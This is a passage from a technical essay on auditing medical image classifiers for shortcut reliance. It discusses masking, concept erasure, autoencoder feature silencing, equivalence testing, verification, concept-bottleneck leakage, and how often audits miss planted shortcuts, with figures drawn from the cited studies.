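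Masking is cruder but doesn't require naming a shortcut in advance. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays. One version showed the full image. Two hid the lungs, either along their exact outline or with a rectangle, and two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. The rectangles matter because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the shape of the lungs.

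Networks trained on images with a rectangle covering the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs recognised only 2 of 35 cases. Networks trained on full images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs. This is strong evidence that the rest of the image helps to predict the labels. Some of that help is legitimate, because the heart lies between the lungs and fluid around a lung can extend past its outline.

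The same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina seemed to show the opposite, that the networks had no shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A network trained and tested on full photographs had an AUC of 0.68. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's exact outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle, close to guessing.

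Sourget and colleagues then changed the size of the visible area. Glaucoma specialists compare the disc with the cup, a hollow inside it, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs only, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network was evidently very sensitive to size. Hiding everything outside the disc could never have revealed this, because the shortcut was inside the region that doctors consider relevant. (The network trained on full photographs may not share the problem, since it never saw a disc cut out along its edge.)

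Checking how much a mask changes the activations can't replace these tests either. In the network trained on full retinal photographs, hiding the disc barely changed the activations before the output, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to those for the full image. Showing only the disc gave an average of 0.69. The AUCs suggest that the disc matters a lot, but an auditor relying on these similarities would conclude that it hardly matters.

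### Training networks that encode more or less of an attribute

Age can't be masked because it doesn't appear in one part of an image, and an editor that made a chest image look older might also add disease. Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues used on the acne classifier, changes the network instead of the image. They added a second output that predicts age from the same activations used for the diagnosis. During training, errors in the age prediction produce corrections to the shared layers, which the researchers multiplied by a chosen number. A positive number makes the layers encode age more strongly, while a negative one makes them suppress it. The researchers trained 125 networks per experiment, using 25 such numbers with five random starts for each.

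For each network, they measured how accurately a linear predictor could recover age from the activations, and how much the network's performance varied with age. To measure this variation, they fitted one logistic regression of the network's yes-or-no answers on age among patients with the disease and another among patients without it, then averaged the absolute values of the two slopes. An average slope of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10.5% per decade in the odds of a yes answer, since *e*^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105.

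If age is a shortcut, networks with a larger age error should perform more equally, so age error should correlate negatively with unequal performance. The researchers checked this for pleural effusion by selecting training images to weaken or strengthen the link between age and disease.

| Training data | Average age gap, patients with and without effusion | Correlation of age error with inequality | *p*-value |
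|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 years | +0.116 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |

The results follow the expected order, and the test detected a shortcut even with an age gap of three years. The test also showed that a classifier for enlarged hearts had a larger performance gap between Black and White patients when it encoded race more strongly (correlation 0.469).

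As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the test can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure the size of its effect. It also evaluates a way of training networks rather than one finished network, as does retraining the binge-drinking network on sex-balanced data. A hospital that has bought a classifier can't run the test, because it can't train 125 versions of the classifier. The inequality measure can also miss some patterns. If a network performs worst on middle-aged patients and equally well on the young and the old, both slopes can be zero.

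### Erasing a concept from the activations

With access to a finished network's activations, an auditor can try to remove the concept there and let the remaining layers compute a new score. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for doing this with the smallest possible average change. For a concept that is either present or absent, let *g* be the difference between the average activations with and without it, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula then becomes

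*r*(*a*) = *a* − *g* × [*g*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − *μ*)] / [*g*ᵀΣ⁻¹*g*].

Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Their average activations are (3, 1) on photographs with a ruler and (1, 1) on an equal number without. Then *g* = (2, 0) and *μ* = (2, 1). The formula changes a photograph's activations from (4, 5) to (2, 5). The first neuron now outputs 2 for every photograph, and the second is unchanged. If the neurons were correlated, the second neuron's activation would also affect how much the formula subtracts.

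After erasure, photographs with and without the concept have the same average activations. *LEACE* proves that this is true if and only if no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess, whichever convex loss function is used. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers and the images the auditor used to fit the formula.

Since almost any disturbance can worsen a network's output, the auditor also needs a control. *LEACE* compares erasing a concept with removing the same number of random directions. In one language model, removing random directions left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing the grammatical class of words at every layer raised it to 1.73. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, apparently because it also damaged other information. An auditor who used only the older method would have overestimated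 how much the model relied on grammatical class.

Erasure can also remove too little. In the earlier example of two neurons that together identify the scanner, each neuron's average is the same for both scanners, so *LEACE* would change nothing. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in four real networks when they applied *LEACE* to activations for photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

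### When the concept and the disease go together

He and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they erased information about chest tubes (drains) from the activations of a network trained on X-rays. In their set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Suppose a score is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, whether or not the image shows a tube. Its average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, erasing the tube concept from them must make these averages equal. If the score still rises by 1 with pneumothorax in both groups, an image with a tube must now score 0.77 lower than one with the same diagnosis and no tube, so erasure has made the score depend on tubes.

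The researchers therefore tested a variant of LEACE that equalises average activations separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. The table gives AUCs on new patients.

| What a classifier tries to detect | Original activations | *LEACE* | Variant within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
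| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After ordinary erasure, a linear probe for tubes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the images the researchers had used to fit the formula. A classifier that was also given the diagnosis could still detect the tubes, with an AUC of 0.771, so an auditor who relied on the linear probe alone would have wrongly reported that they were gone. The linear pneumothorax classifier detected treated cases less reliably than untreated ones, as the calculation predicts. Cooke and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a classifier they trained on X-rays edited to add one finding each, which tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

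A fall in accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relied on the concept, at least when the concept and the disease usually occur together. Erasing within each diagnosis avoids this problem but needs enough images of every combination of concept and diagnosis. Only about 34 images in each test set showed a tube without pneumothorax, and the formula's direction among 768 activations had to be estimated from only about 100 images.

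### Silencing autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder allows more selective removal. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues train one on the activations of the last layer before the output and calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, rebuild the activations from the rest and pass them to the original output layer.

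One test used photographs from ISIC in which half of the benign lesions, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, had a coloured bandage. Malignant lesions with a bandage were the hardest group. With 25 labelled photographs from each of the four combinations of bandage and diagnosis, silencing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on this group from 33.5% to 74.9%. AlexNet, an older network, improved only from 38.6% to 52.8%, or to 58.9% with 200 photographs per combination.

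The ResNet-50 result is good evidence that the silenced features strongly affected its predictions. AlexNet may still have been using bandages, or it may be poor at recognising these melanomas. Comparing AlexNet's scores for the same lesions with and without a bandage would distinguish these explanations. An auditor has reason to run that comparison because the melanoma classifier in the SemanticLens study remained sensitive to artifacts after the neurons named after them were deleted.

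On photographs of birds, accuracy stayed high until the researchers had silenced more than 70% of the features. A repair therefore doesn't need a carefully chosen percentage, but overall accuracy can also stay the same when an auditor silences a feature that matters to a few images. The auditor should record the change in each score, and also rebuild the activations without silencing anything, because the autoencoder's own errors can change the score.

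### From a measured effect to a bounded claim

Any of these experiments can fail to find a statistically significant effect simply because its sample is too small. An equivalence test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the average effect is at least as large as the tolerance margin, in either direction. The auditor has to reject this hypothesis before claiming that the effect is small.

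The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average effect and checks whether all of it lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%.

Suppose an auditor adds a ruler to 400 photographs, each of a different patient, and the predicted probability of melanoma rises by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.3. The 90% interval is 0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.3, or about −0.09 to 0.89. If the hospital chose a margin of 1 percentage point before the experiment, the classifier passes.

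With 25 photographs and the same spread between patients, the standard error would be 1.2, and the same average would give an interval of −1.57 to 2.37. Neither experiment would show a significant effect in an ordinary significance test, but only the larger one supports a claim that the average effect is within the margin.

The auditor has to count patients rather than photographs. Four photographs of the same mole provide less information than photographs of four different moles, so treating repeat photographs as independent makes the interval too narrow. He et al. avoid this by resampling whole patients when they calculate their intervals.

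They also set a margin in advance for the claim that their variant of *LEACE* left no more information about tubes than the original did. The difference in AUC was −0.004 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.014), well below their margin of 0.0785. But they had based the margin on how much the measurement varies by chance, and they caution that it is not a tolerance for additional leakage. A hospital should base its margin on what change could affect a patient's care, because a margin based on noise gets wider as the test gets noisier.

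### An average can hide a few large changes

An average change of 0.4 points could mean that every score moves by 0.4, or that the ruler raises the score by 20 points for 2% of patients and does nothing to the others (0.02 × 20 = 0.4). In the second case, the classifier would overstate the probability of melanoma by 20 points for eight people in a sample of 400. The standard error would be only 0.14 and the interval about 0.17 to 0.63, so the classifier would pass even more easily.

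Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, as in the scanner example, and with enough patients the classifier will pass.

The auditor should therefore also count the patients whose scores change by more than some limit, such as 5 points. Eight out of 400 patients is 2%, and a one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the true share at no more than about 3.6%. If no patient exceeds the limit, the bound is 0.75%, because 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ is about 5%. To show that fewer than one patient in a thousand exceeds the limit, the auditor would need 2,995 patients, none of whom exceeds it. This is the same number needed to find a rare concept in the audit images.

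A bounded claim might then be that adding this ruler along the lower edge changes the network's average predicted probability of melanoma by less than 1 percentage point, and changes the individual prediction by more than 5 points in fewer than 0.75% of patients like those tested. This claim covers only one ruler design in one position. The six scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested had very different effects, so a claim about all six would require each to pass the test.

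### What a proof can cover

Formal verification tries to replace testing on a sample with a proof. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and determines whether the property holds for every input in the set. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all cases efficiently, but recent verifiers handle much larger networks than earlier ones. Many of them compute bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

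Suppose an auditor blends a fixed picture of a ruler into one photograph with opacity *o*, from 0 to 1. A neuron computes ReLU(2*o* − 1) and contributes three times its activation to the score. The input to ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the activation lies between 0 and 1, and the ruler can change the score by at most 3 through this neuron. This bound holds for every opacity, including untested ones, but only for this photograph and this picture of a ruler.

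Such limits can also be too wide. If two neurons both output *o* and the score subtracts one from the other, the true effect is zero. But a verifier that treats the neurons separately will allow anything from −1 to 1. Failing to prove that an effect is small therefore doesn't show that it is large.

A proof about rulers in general needs a mathematical definition of a ruler. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly notes that correctness is hard to define precisely for image classifiers. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use the image-text model CLIP to define concepts. They average CLIP's representations of several captions about a concept to get a direction for it. They then fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the classifier's activations to CLIP's representation of the same image.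 They measure the concept's strength in an image as the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the concept's direction.

Developers can then write rules such as "if the prediction is truck, wheels are stronger than ears", and a verifier can check them for a whole region of activations. The proof is about similarities computed with CLIP and the linear map, so if either represents wheels badly, the rule can hold throughout the region while the network ignores the wheels in actual photographs.

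These rules also apply to one image at a time, while non-reliance is about how the score differs between two images. An auditor can bound this difference in the last layer before the score by assuming that a ruler moves the activations along a known direction *v*. For output weights *w*, moving a distance *t* along *v* changes the score by *t*(*w* · *v*). With *w* = (2, −1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the change is 0.4*t*, so a movement of up to 2.5 changes the score by at most 1 for every possible image.

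But suppose a real ruler moves the activations 2 units along *v* and 0.5 units along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to *v*. The total movement is (1.6, 1.3), and the score changes by 2 × 1.6 − 1.3 = 1.9. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about rulers was wrong. An auditor can test that assumption only with images of real rulers, which brings back the problem of sampling.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for counterexamples instead. They attach linear probes to the network's hidden layers and write rules that combine the probes with the prediction, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An algorithm then looks for the smallest change to an image that breaks the rule. They note that the probes are imperfect, so the search may fool a probe instead of exposing a fault in the network's reasoning. The paper reports no experiments.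 A search like this could refute a claim that the network doesn't rely on a concept, but failing to find a counterexample wouldn't prove the claim.

### Designs that leave the concept out

A vendor might try to keep a classifier from relying on rulers by building it as a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "irregular border" and "blue-white veil", and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. If rulers aren't among the concepts, it may seem that they can't affect the diagnosis.

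Concept predictions can carry information about whether a ruler is in the image, because they are usually numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the model gives "irregular border" a value of 0.9 when there is no ruler and 0.8 when there is one. Both values mean the border is irregular, but the second stage can learn to treat 0.8 as a sign of a benign mole.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it by asking how much more a predicted concept *ĉ* reveals about the label *y* than the true concept *c* does:

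leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *I* is the information that one variable carries about another and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. If the true border reveals 0.20 bits about a label with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the predicted border reveals 0.35, the leakage is 0.15. The benchmark averages this over the concepts, so if only one of 20 concepts leaks, the reported figure is 0.0075.

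A model can also score low on leakage because it bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants, and 0.002 for the fourth design. The fourth scores so low because it predicts the label directly from the image. A ruler in the image could therefore affect its diagnosis without passing through any concept, a route that *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a side channel.

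The leakage measure also depends on the choice of audit images. If rulers are equally common among benign and malignant moles in those images, knowing whether an image contains a ruler doesn't help predict the label. The measure could then be zero even for a model that lowers its melanoma score whenever a ruler is present.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. If the best possible predictor using the true concepts is 80% accurate and the model is 86% accurate, the extra 6 points must come from other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that they carry no information about the images or their classes. Accuracy above chance then reveals leakage. Both tests expose leaks well, but a model can pass them and still use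 rulers in a way that doesn't improve its accuracy.

Some designs round every concept to yes or no before predicting the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of limiting the information that gets through. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. But if a ruler in the image lowers the value for a borderline mole from 0.55 to 0.45, the rounded answer changes from "irregular" to "regular". The diagnosis may then change because of the ruler, even though the concept's name refers only to the mole's irregularity.

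Removing the concept before the network receives the image gives a stronger guarantee. If cropping produces the same pixels whether or not a ruler was present, the score must also be the same, so the auditor needs to check only the crop. Cropping works when the ruler lies well away from the mole, but not when it overlaps the mole or casts a shadow on it. Cropping also cannot remove a patient's age or the characteristics of a scanner.

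## How often audits miss a planted shortcut

An audit's miss rate is how often it passes a classifier as clean when the classifier does rely on the concept. The lower the miss rate, the more a clean audit should reassure a hospital.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers come up for audit and 300 of them rely on rulers. The audit catches 60% of those 300 and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 700. It therefore passes 120 classifiers that use rulers and 630 that don't, so 120 of the 750 clean results, or 16%, are wrong. An audit that catches 95% would pass only 15 of the 300, and the share would drop to 15/645, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of classifiers that rely on the concept, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

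chance of reliance after a clean result = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The share of classifiers that use rulers to begin with matters too. If it were only 5%, a classifier that passed the weaker audit would also have about a 2% chance of using them. An audit that never finds anything has a 100% miss rate and no false alarms. It leaves the chance unchanged, but its reports look the same as those of a good audit of a classifier that doesn't use rulers.

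Nobody can measure a miss rate on commercial classifiers without knowing which of them rely on the concept. Researchers therefore create classifiers for which they know the answer. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a network, check that adding the mark to new images changes its predictions, and then run the audit. (The artificial microscope artifact in the ICON experiments was a plant of this kind.)

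### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray. To recreate this situation, they trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. For example, they added the tag "MGH" to every pre-puberty hand X-ray.

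The researchers measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images that didn't contain the mark and that the network assigned to another class, added the mark, and calculated the share that switched to the marked class. If 180 of 200 such X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when they get the tag, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

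The experiments exclude networks that fall between the two cut-offs, so they cover only very strong reliance. A network would be dangerous in a hospital if a tag changed 40% of its diagnoses, but the experiments would have excluded it. The definition of "normal" is also generous, since it includes a network with a score of 0.09, where the tag still changes about one prediction in eleven.

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, heatmaps that show how much each pixel matters to a prediction, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. They compared explanations in three ways.

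| Measure | Explanations compared | What a high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious network on marked images, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the mark | The method reveals a mark that the auditor knows to include |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks, both on unmarked images | Nothing alerts an auditor who doesn't know about the mark |
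| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks, both on marked images | The method may wrongly accuse a normal network |

For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In these results for hand X-rays, the first column of each pair covers three types of heatmap. The second covers guided backpropagation, a type that keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

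| Measure | Tag, three types | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three types | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the auditor supplied tagged images, but they failed to highlight the blur even in blurred images. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks that ignored it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag and most prone to false alarms. Earlier studies had found that maps of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers, so the maps may mostly trace whatever is conspicuous in the image.

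TCAV did better with the visible marks. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV separated spurious networks from normal ones with few false alarms, but it failed with the blur. They also tested six anatomical concepts that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV scores for these did not differ significantly between normal and spurious networks, so an auditor who tested only anatomical concepts would have had no warning of the tag.

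The training-image rankings had a similar limitation. For a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags if the network was spurious, but an auditor would have to start with a tagged image and notice the pattern. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. This share was higher in spurious networks, so the check could make an auditor more confident in a faulty network.

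### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed networks. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

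| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who both knew about possible spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. The explanations helped the other participants somewhat, lowering their median rating of the network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

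It is less clear whether the warning made people better at telling the networks apart. With TCAV, the spurious network's median was one point below the normal network's in both groups, and the warning lowered both medians by a point. The warning may just have made participants more suspicious, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

The study is good evidence that people can look at an explanation and fail to see a shortcut. It doesn't give a miss rate, because a median rating can't be converted into the number of participants who would have approved the spurious network. Most people also find dog breeds easier than X-rays, and a radiologist might notice different things.

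### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They invented an ideal heatmap method, which always highlights the planted stripe if the network uses it, and a useless one that outputs random noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise. The figures for real heatmaps are also hard to interpret, because two normal networks with different starting weights can produce different heatmaps. A similarity of 0.37 therefore means little without knowing what is typical for such a pair.

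Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a clean network. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in pictures of simple shapes, and trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks for each mark. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

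| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Rendered 3D shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every explanation method's output therefore contained some information about the shortcut. With the 3D shapes, the reader was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps for unmarked images from classes that the mark had never accompanied, in which people can see nothing suspicious. The reader was least accurate with concept extraction, the most similar of the three methods to a concept audit, in five of the six comparisons with the other methods on the same mark and data set.

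The two studies are compatible because they test different things. The reader was trained on 70 networks that relied on the same mark it was later tested on, so it had learned how that mark changes an explanation. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. To get them, the auditor would have to suspect the square already and train dozens of networks to use it. An auditor who suspected the square could more easily add it to some images and see whether the prediction changes. A test in which the reader is trained on squares and stripes and then tested on noise would be closer to the hospital's problem.

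The scores also combine misses with false alarms, so they don't give the miss rate. If half the networks are spurious, an accuracy of 0.83 could mean that the reader misses 17% of the spurious networks and wrongly flags 17% of the clean ones, or that it misses 34% of the spurious networks and flags no clean ones.

### Planted artifacts in medical networks

Pahde and colleagues planted artifacts in three kinds of medical image and in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They then looked for the artifacts with several methods that cluster relevance scores for pixels or neurons, rather than activations. These scores are similar to those in the SemanticLens audit.

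One of them, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), groups images for which the network seems to have used similar evidence. An auditor needs many images for this because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a heatmap can look sensible if that image doesn't contain the shortcut. Another method groups neurons that contribute to the same predictions. A third, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), divides a class into several typical patterns of relevance and shows example images for each.

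In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of images or recordings from other classes that the networks assigned to the affected class after the researchers added the artifact. Without the artifact, that share was at most 0.12.

| Planted artifact | Share of the affected class | False-positive rate with artifact | Clusters of images (SpRAy) | Clusters of neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
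| Microscope circle, skin photographs | 20% of melanomas | 0.85–0.88 | Separate cluster | Separate cluster | Found |
| Timestamp, images of the gut | 10% of diseased cases | 0.39–0.70 | Separate cluster | Group of related neurons | Found |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 10% of enlarged hearts | 0.58–0.97 | Separate cluster | Not found | Found |
| Static noise, ECGs | 50% of cases of a thickened heart wall | 0.43 | Cluster, but not an unusual one | Separate cluster | Found |

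The false-positive rate is close to the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, and only two of the ten networks are clearly above their cut-off of 0.85. The experiments therefore include weaker reliance, which a hospital would also care about. Overall accuracy can hide such reliance. Adding noise to the ECGs lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the network then misdiagnosed 43% of the unaffected recordings.

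Each artifact was found by at least one method. But clustering neurons did not reveal the extra brightness in either of the two types of network for which Pahde and colleagues describe the result. The neurons' top images didn't look noticeably bright, so nobody could have named those neurons correctly. The ECG noise was present in half the affected class, so the recordings that contained it formed a large, ordinary-looking cluster. An auditor who inspects only unusual clusters can miss a shortcut because the network uses it so often.

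These results don't give a miss rate, because Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted, and someone looking for brightness will recognise a cluster of bright X-rays more easily than someone who isn't. They also didn't measure how often the methods flag a clean network. An auditor who runs four methods and investigates every finding will miss fewer shortcuts, but if each method has an independent false-alarm rate of 10%, at least one will flag about 34% of clean networks.

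Delzer and Bender used planted shortcuts under harder conditions, with few images and a very strong correlation between shortcut and label. They report that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. This is plausible, since the images that break the correlation may be too few to form a cluster.

### The closest thing to a miss rate for clustering

No published study seems to have measured how often an audit that clusters activations misses planted shortcuts in medical classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation step of ACE, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. The 25% is a rate per image, so it doesn't show how many audits would find the tag. With about 50 images per class, 12 or 13 would supply a tag segment, which might be enough to form a cluster, but there may be nothing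 to cluster for the blur.

The closest available counts come from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. A blindspot is a recognisable group of images on which a network does much worse than on the rest. The researchers planted blindspots by giving every training image in the group the wrong label. For example, a network that detects squares might learn to output "no square" whenever the image also contains a circle. The network's output then depends on the circle, but the circle isn't a shortcut in the usual sense because it doesn't help to predict the correct label.

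They tested four methods that divide images into groups and look for groups with many errors. In 100 experiments with artificial images, a method got credit for finding a blindspot if it returned groups that were each at least 80% blindspot images and together covered at least 80% of the blindspot. In 65 experiments with everyday photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Basis for grouping the images | Blindspots missed, artificial images | Blindspots missed, photographs |
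|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The network's own activations, reduced to two dimensions, and its confidence | 12% | 52% |
| Spotlight | The network's own activations | 21% | 86% |
| Domino | Representations from CLIP | 36% | 62% |
| Barlow | Activations of a separate network | 57% | 91% |

Even the best method missed about half the blindspots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. With the figures from the start (a 30% chance of reliance before the audit and a 10% false alarm rate), a clean audit with a 52% miss rate would lower the chance of reliance only to 20%.

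All four methods did worse when a network had more blindspots, often because they merged several blindspots into one group. Most also did worse when the blindspots were rarer. The researchers chose each method's settings using 20 extra experiments with known answers, and a hospital auditing a single classifier doesn't have such experiments.

A shortcut may be even harder for these methods to find, because they search for errors. If every ruler in the audit images lies next to a benign mole, a classifier that treats rulers as a sign of a benign mole will be right each time, leaving no errors to group. On the other hand, the test didn't involve a human reviewer, who might have recognised a blindspot from a group that narrowly failed the thresholds.

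The photograph experiments also show why researchers have to check that the network learned the planted shortcut. Plumb and colleagues set up 90 experiments, but the network learned all the intended blindspots in only 65. Without this check, they would have blamed the methods for missing faults that weren't there.

### How many trials are enough

If a method catches the planted shortcut in all 20 networks an auditor tests it on, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. This limit is calculated in the same way as the bound on patients whose scores change too much. After *n* independent successes, the largest miss rate *m* allowed at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

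| Planted shortcuts, all caught | Largest miss rate at 95% confidence | Chance of reliance after a clean audit, if the miss rate is that high |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 20% |
| 20 | 14% | 6% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

The last column again assumes a 30% starting chance and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the method misses one of the 20, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 14% to about 22%. The four artifacts that Pahde and colleagues planted correspond to the first row, even if all four count as fair trials.

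The calculation also requires the trials to resemble the case in question. If a method catches ten tags and misses ten blurs, its overall miss rate of 50% is not a good estimate for either artifact. The ten tag results are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for tags and provide no evidence about blurs. Similarly, twenty networks that differ only in their starting weights test only one artifact. The trials should also vary how strongly the network relies on the artifact, because a method that catches a tag with a spurious score of 0.9 may miss one with a score of 0.2.

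The auditor shouldn't know which networks contain a planted shortcut, or what the shortcut is. Including networks without one prevents the auditor from assuming that every network has a shortcut, and also makes it possible to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Whether planted artifacts resemble clinical concepts

A pasted tag looks the same in every image, whereas real rulers vary in design, position and angle, and dermatologists place them beside both benign and malignant moles. This difference, along with the large drop in performance from artificial images to photographs, suggests that audits miss real shortcuts more often than planted ones.

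Evidence from medical networks is mixed on whether planted artifacts are easier to detect than real ones. Pahde and colleagues used linear probes to detect both kinds. For the planted brightness, the AUC was 1.0 in every layer they tested. For pacemakers, a real artifact in the same X-rays, it ranged from 0.70 in an early layer of one network to 0.98 in a later one. For real rulers and band-aids, it was between 0.97 and 1.0, so some real artifacts are as easy to detect as planted ones. These AUCs measure how well a network encodes an artifact, not whether an audit would find it, but they suggest that the kind of artifact matters more than whether someone planted it.

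Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether blindspots planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones. When they plotted networks' activations in two dimensions, several natural blindspots known from earlier research formed separate groups, but many of these groups were so small or oddly shaped that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to find them.

Some shortcuts can't be pasted into an image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the example of pathology models that encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' methods of preparing tissue. Researchers can plant such a concept by selecting real images instead of editing them. *SpurBreast* (2025) does this with breast MRI scans. It examines more than 100 features of patients, machines and imaging protocols and chooses two, the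 scanner's magnetic field strength and the image's orientation. It then selects training scans so that each feature correlates with the diagnosis. Networks trained on these scans did well on validation scans with the same correlation and poorly on scans without it.

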